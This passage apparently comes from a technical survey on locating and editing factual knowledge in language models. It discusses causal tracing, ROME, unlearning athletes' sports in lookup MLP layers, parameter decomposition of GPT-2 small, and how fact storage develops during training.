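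The drop after layer 15 probably means that attention heads have by then copied the year from the title to the position where the model answers. Steering can therefore show when the model reads a fact from a name, but it shows much less about where the fact came from, because adding a vector at layer 8 has the same effect whichever earlier layer supplied the original year. The original year also remains in the activation, but the new one outweighs it.

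### Causal tracing and editing a single fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, developed the best-known method for locating facts, causal tracing, which involves three runs of the model. In the first, the model completes a sentence such as "The Space Needle is in the city of", and the experimenter saves every activation. In the second, random noise added to the embeddings of the name prevents the model from answering "Seattle". The third repeats the noisy run but restores one saved activation. The effect of that activation is

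P(Seattle, with the activation restored) − P(Seattle, noisy run).

For example, if restoring the activation raises the probability from 1% to 31%, the effect is 0.30. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, restoring activations at the last token of the name in the middle layers had large effects, and much of this came from the MLP layers.

Restoring an activation also restores what all the earlier layers contributed to it, so a large effect does not show that the weights at that layer hold the fact. Meng and colleagues therefore tried to confirm the location by changing the weights there. Their editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), treats the second matrix W of an MLP layer as a memory. W turns the neurons' activations k into the layer's output, Wk. To move the Space Needle to Paris, the method takes the neurons' activations k* at the end of "Space Needle" and searches for an output v*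 that makes the model answer "Paris". As Kowshik and Feucht set out, the new matrix is

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ,

where C = KKᵀ and the columns of K are the neurons' activations on other text. Requiring that Ŵk* = v* gives

Λ = (v* − Wk*) / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*).

For any other input k, the layer's output changes by

(v* − Wk*) · (k*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*).

The fraction is 1 for the Space Needle and close to zero for inputs that activate unrelated combinations of neurons, so the edit doesn't change most other facts. Ordinary fine-tuning of GPT-J always produced the new answer but also made the model wrong on nearly 90% of the prompts about similar subjects.

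Edits worked best at the last token of the name. They carried over to rephrased questions most reliably at layer 18, one of the middle layers identified by causal tracing. Meng and colleagues took this agreement to confirm that the MLPs in these middle layers store the facts.

### How an edit can leave the old fact in place

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) disputed that inference in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*. According to Kowshik and Feucht's summary, they found that causal tracing gives no insight into which MLP layer is best to edit, and that edits can succeed in layers other than the traced ones. Both sets of results can be right, because Meng and colleagues compared averages over many facts. Both averages could peak in the middle layers even if tracing an individual fact doesn't help show where to edit it.

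A successful edit is poor evidence of where a fact was stored. The edit formula includes Wk*, the layer's original output for the name, but the edit works whatever that output was. It adds Paris even if the layer originally contributed nothing about Seattle. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) notes that ROME can treat any linear transformation as a memory, and applies it to several matrices in Mamba, which is not a transformer.

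An edit may therefore leave the old fact in place and add a new one that outweighs it. Suppose early layers add 5 points to the score for basketball at an athlete's name, and an edit in a middle layer adds 9 points to the score for baseball. The model will answer "baseball". But a probe on the layers before the edit still detects basketball, and the model might still answer "basketball" to a differently worded question that relies on other components.

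Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, describe another way this can happen. In a later layer, "basketball" may already be part of the activation, so an edit there can make the layer turn basketball into football without changing how the model connects the athlete with basketball. They tested where GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers, stores the fact for "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of". Causal tracing suggested MLP layers 0 to 5 as candidates for an edit. When they set the output of the most promising layer to zero, the model could still produce the correct sport.

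They call this conclusive evidence that the fact is not in that layer. It shows that the model can recall the fact without the layer, but the layer could still hold one of several copies. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) cites a finding that facts learned in fine-tuning are stored redundantly across layers, and extends the idea of task-dependent storage to facts from pretraining. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) takes the view that models also retrieve facts redundantly. If there are several copies, removing one layer at a time can miss all of them.

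Researchers still use both tracing and edits. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) repeats causal tracing on Gemma 2 2B and edits layers 3 to 10, where blocking the MLP layers reduced recall most compared with blocking attention. It also tests edits in eight ranges of layers on the same 1,000 facts, which is a more direct way to find where edits work than tracing alone. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) counts editing studies as part of the "strong empirical evidence" that MLP layers store facts. The objection by Hase and colleagues applies to that inference too, although other evidence, such as the removal experiments in Pythia, also favours MLP layers.

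### Changing athletes' sports in the lookup layers

Guo and colleagues tested directly for leftover facts. In the Gemma and Llama models where they had trained sport probes, they fine-tuned only selected parts of the model and compared several ways of selecting them. One method selected the early MLP layers in which the sport becomes readable, which they call the fact lookup layers. Others used causal tracing or attribution patching, a faster approximation of causal tracing, to rank components by their effect on the model's output. For comparison, they also fine-tuned random components, all MLP layers, or the whole model.

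To edit an athlete's sport, they minimised a sum of three losses:

L = λ₁L_injection + λ₂L_retain + λ₃L_SFT.

The first loss is low when the model gives the new, false sport. The second keeps other athletes' sports unchanged, and the third preserves the model's predictions on general text. Unlearning replaces the first loss with one that pushes the probability of the correct sport towards zero.

Nearly every selection could change the answer to the prompt used in training, so the informative tests used a different form of the question. In the multiple-choice test, the model had to choose between football, baseball, basketball and golf. The table shows the results after training a model to unlearn the sport of every basketball player. Lower numbers are better in the first two columns.

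| Components trained | Basketball players, original prompt | Basketball players, multiple choice | Other athletes, original prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 0% | 77% | 100% |
| Causal tracing | 20% | 85% | 99.8% |
| Lookup MLP layers | 0.2% | 11% | 99.5% |
| All MLP layers | 0% | 28% | 99.4% |
| Whole model | 0% | 20% | 98.5% |
| Random components | 95% | 82% | 98.0% |

With attribution patching, the model never gave the right sport in the original format but picked it 77% of the time in the multiple-choice test. This is what we would expect if the objection about a louder fact were right. Training had blocked one way of retrieving the sport but left others.

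The lookup layers did best, with a score of 11%, but a model that had forgotten the players' sports and guessed evenly would pick basketball 25% of the time. A lower score means that the model avoids basketball. All the players whose sport it had to forget play basketball and none of the others do, so training could have taught it to avoid the word instead of making it forget facts about individuals. Training the whole model also gave a score below 25%, so the lookup layers have a clear advantage only over the traced components.

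Changing the sport of only a few athletes avoids this problem. Guo and colleagues chose 16 or 64 athletes at random and assigned each athlete one of the two incorrect sports, while other players of the same sports kept theirs. In the multiple-choice test, only edits to the lookup layers carried over to a meaningful degree. They led the other methods by more than 40% in how often the model chose the new sport. When the researchers instead changed all the players of one sport to golf, most methods did about equally well.

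They then retrained the edited models on the real sports of half the edited athletes and tested them on the other half. Athletes' sports are largely independent facts, so this retraining should restore few that an edit has erased. It recovered up to 63% of the original answers after edits to traced components, compared with about 20% after edits to the lookup layers. Guessing evenly among the three sports would give 33%. But edits to the whole model, to all MLP layers or to random components were competitive with edits to the lookup layers. The test is therefore stronger evidence against editing traced components than for editing the lookup layers in particular.

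Probes on the edited athletes showed a similar pattern. After edits to the lookup layers, they detected the original sport less often than after any other edit and detected the new sport earlier. In Gemma 2 9B, however, training all MLP layers, random MLP layers or the whole model gave similar results.

The original sport was bound to remain readable in Gemma 7B's early layers, because both tracing methods mostly selected later MLP layers to edit, and changing a later layer cannot affect the activations before it. The result is still the clearest demonstration that an edit can change the answer and leave the old fact in place, but it doesn't show that the fact originated in the lookup layers.

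Guo and colleagues tested more directly where the fact is stored by setting a chosen subset of weights to zero instead of adjusting them. This makes it harder to write in a new fact that overrides the old one. When they removed weights from traced components, accuracy on the edited athletes fell to 0%, so the edit was steering the model away from the right answer. When they removed weights from the lookup layers, accuracy fell to about 33%, as expected from guessing without the fact. Removing weights from anywhere in the model had the same effect in the original format, but only removals from the lookup layers carried over fully to multiple choice.

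The experiments make it likely that several ways of asking for an athlete's sport depend on the early MLP layers. They don't rule out an earlier source, because if an earlier component supplied some of the information about the sport, training could teach the lookup layers to cancel it. The methods being compared also overlap, since for a set of 16 general facts, the components that causal tracing selected included 36% of the lookup weights. The lookup layers for those facts had about 1.1 billion weights, so even a perfect result would narrow a fact's location only to a large block of the model.

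### Removing a sport from GPT-2 small

Christensen and Smith looked for much smaller pieces. Their method, stochastic parameter decomposition, writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple parts,

W = Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ,

where each part responds to one direction in its input and writes along one direction in its output. For a given text, the method learns an importance g_c between 0 and 1 for each part. During training, it multiplies every part by a random number between g_c and 1 and requires the model's output to stay nearly the same. A part with an importance of 0 can therefore be switched off without much effect, while one with an importance of 1 has to stay fully on. The method also penalises importance, so it tries to explain the output with as few parts as possible.

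They applied this to GPT-2 small with only two sentences, "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of basketball" and "Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf". For both sentences together, 96 parts were active. In the first MLP layer, two of them were active only for Bryant, at the tokens "obe" and "Bryant", and one was active only for Woods, at "Woods". To remove a part from the original model, they took out the component of W along its two directions:

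W ← W − (ûᵀW v̂) û v̂ᵀ,

where û and v̂ are u and v scaled to length 1. This made the model much less likely to name the athlete's sport and left the other athlete's largely unaffected. They also checked the removals against a list of 100 other facts, to make sure that the effect was not limited to the two training sentences.

For Bryant, Christensen and Smith found the largest effect when they removed a part at both tokens. They think this is because "Kobe" alone is strongly associated with basketball, whereas "Tiger" usually isn't a person's name. If so, some of what the model stores about Bryant is an association with one rare word, which it can use before the surname appears.

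They suggest that the network may have stored the facts in these parts, which are earlier than the middle layers that Meng and colleagues identified. Two examples can support the narrower claim that something in this model's first MLP layer matters for predicting the sports of two exceptionally famous athletes. The part at "Woods" might encode golf, or it might encode who Tiger Woods is, in which case removing it should also damage other facts about him, such as his nationality. Tests on other golfers and on other people called Woods or Bryant would also be useful.

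The first MLP layer is hard to test this way because the rest of the model depends on it so heavily. When Christensen and Smith set its whole output to zero, the probability of the right sport fell to zero, but they don't count this as evidence about storage because removing the layer destroys the model. A small removal might also spoil the word representation that later layers need to look up the sport.

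The result also doesn't contradict the circuit in Pythia. Pythia's first MLP layer receives only the last token of the name, so it can't do the lookup. In GPT-2, attention runs before the MLP in each layer, so at "Woods" the first MLP layer can already have information about "Tiger". Models may also retrieve facts about very famous people by a more direct route, as the early entity cells that Yona and colleagues found in Qwen suggest.

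### From sport to athlete

After removing the part for Tiger Woods, Christensen and Smith gave the model the prompt "The most famous athlete in golf is". The model still output "Tiger Woods". The removal had damaged the step from athlete to sport but not the step from sport to athlete.

This is expected because the removed part responds at the token "Woods", which the reversed prompt doesn't contain. The model has to start from "golf" and produce the name, which requires different weights. If the same weights served both directions, the removal should have disrupted both.

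Training experiments also show that a model trained on "A is B" does not learn "B is A", a finding that both *The Future of Facts* (2026) and *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* cite. A model trained on many sentences that begin with a player's name and end with his sport could therefore still fail to name him when given the sport and a description. The training text surely contains plenty of sentences about Tiger Woods in both directions.

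A sport probe at the end of an athlete's name tests only the step from athlete to sport. A score of 98% does not measure how many of those athletes the model could name if given "baseball", and changing the weights behind the score may leave that ability intact. A thorough test of whether a model has unlearned that someone plays basketball would therefore also include prompts to name basketball players.

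### Storage over the course of training

Models learn facts gradually, so researchers can also track how the components involved change during training. *Time Course MechInterp* (Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) does this for OLMo 7B, an open model whose developers released many intermediate versions. It compares 40 early snapshots with the final model on ten kinds of fact. One is the sport a person plays, with 12 examples including Kobe Bryant and Roger Federer.

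The model first reached 80% accuracy on a group of mostly place facts, which also included the sports, after about 104 billion training tokens. It took 293 billion to reach the same accuracy on facts whose answer is a person's name, such as the director of a film. Hakimi and colleagues think names are harder because the training text contains many more prominent people than prominent places. A sport is an even easier answer in this respect, since there are only a few common ones.

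They traced the largest contributions back from each predicted token to see which components took part. The number of active attention heads grew from 113 to 423 out of 1,024. The heads that contributed only to particular answers changed most. In the last snapshot before the final model, their overlap with the final set was only 0.2, where 1 would mean identical sets. But that snapshot came after 838 billion tokens, so the heads still had more than two thirds of training in which to change. MLP layers kept their roles more consistently, and most of them contributed to almost every kind of text.

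The stable role of the MLP layers is consistent with those layers storing the facts while attention heads learn to retrieve them, but the method couldn't have shown much else. Hakimi and colleagues treated each MLP layer as one unit, and a unit with thousands of neurons is likely to contribute to everything. They acknowledge this and note that they set a higher threshold for MLP layers than for heads. A layer's role could have appeared constant even if its individual neurons changed completely.

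*The Future of Facts* finds that models learn to recall facts and to recognise them at different points in training, in the same order across model families and sizes. A partly trained model may therefore have one ability without the other, and a probe's score at that stage could match either or neither. Pythia comes with saved intermediate versions, so one could train a sport probe on each to test whether the sport becomes readable in the same early layers throughout training, and whether it becomes readable before the model can name the sport.
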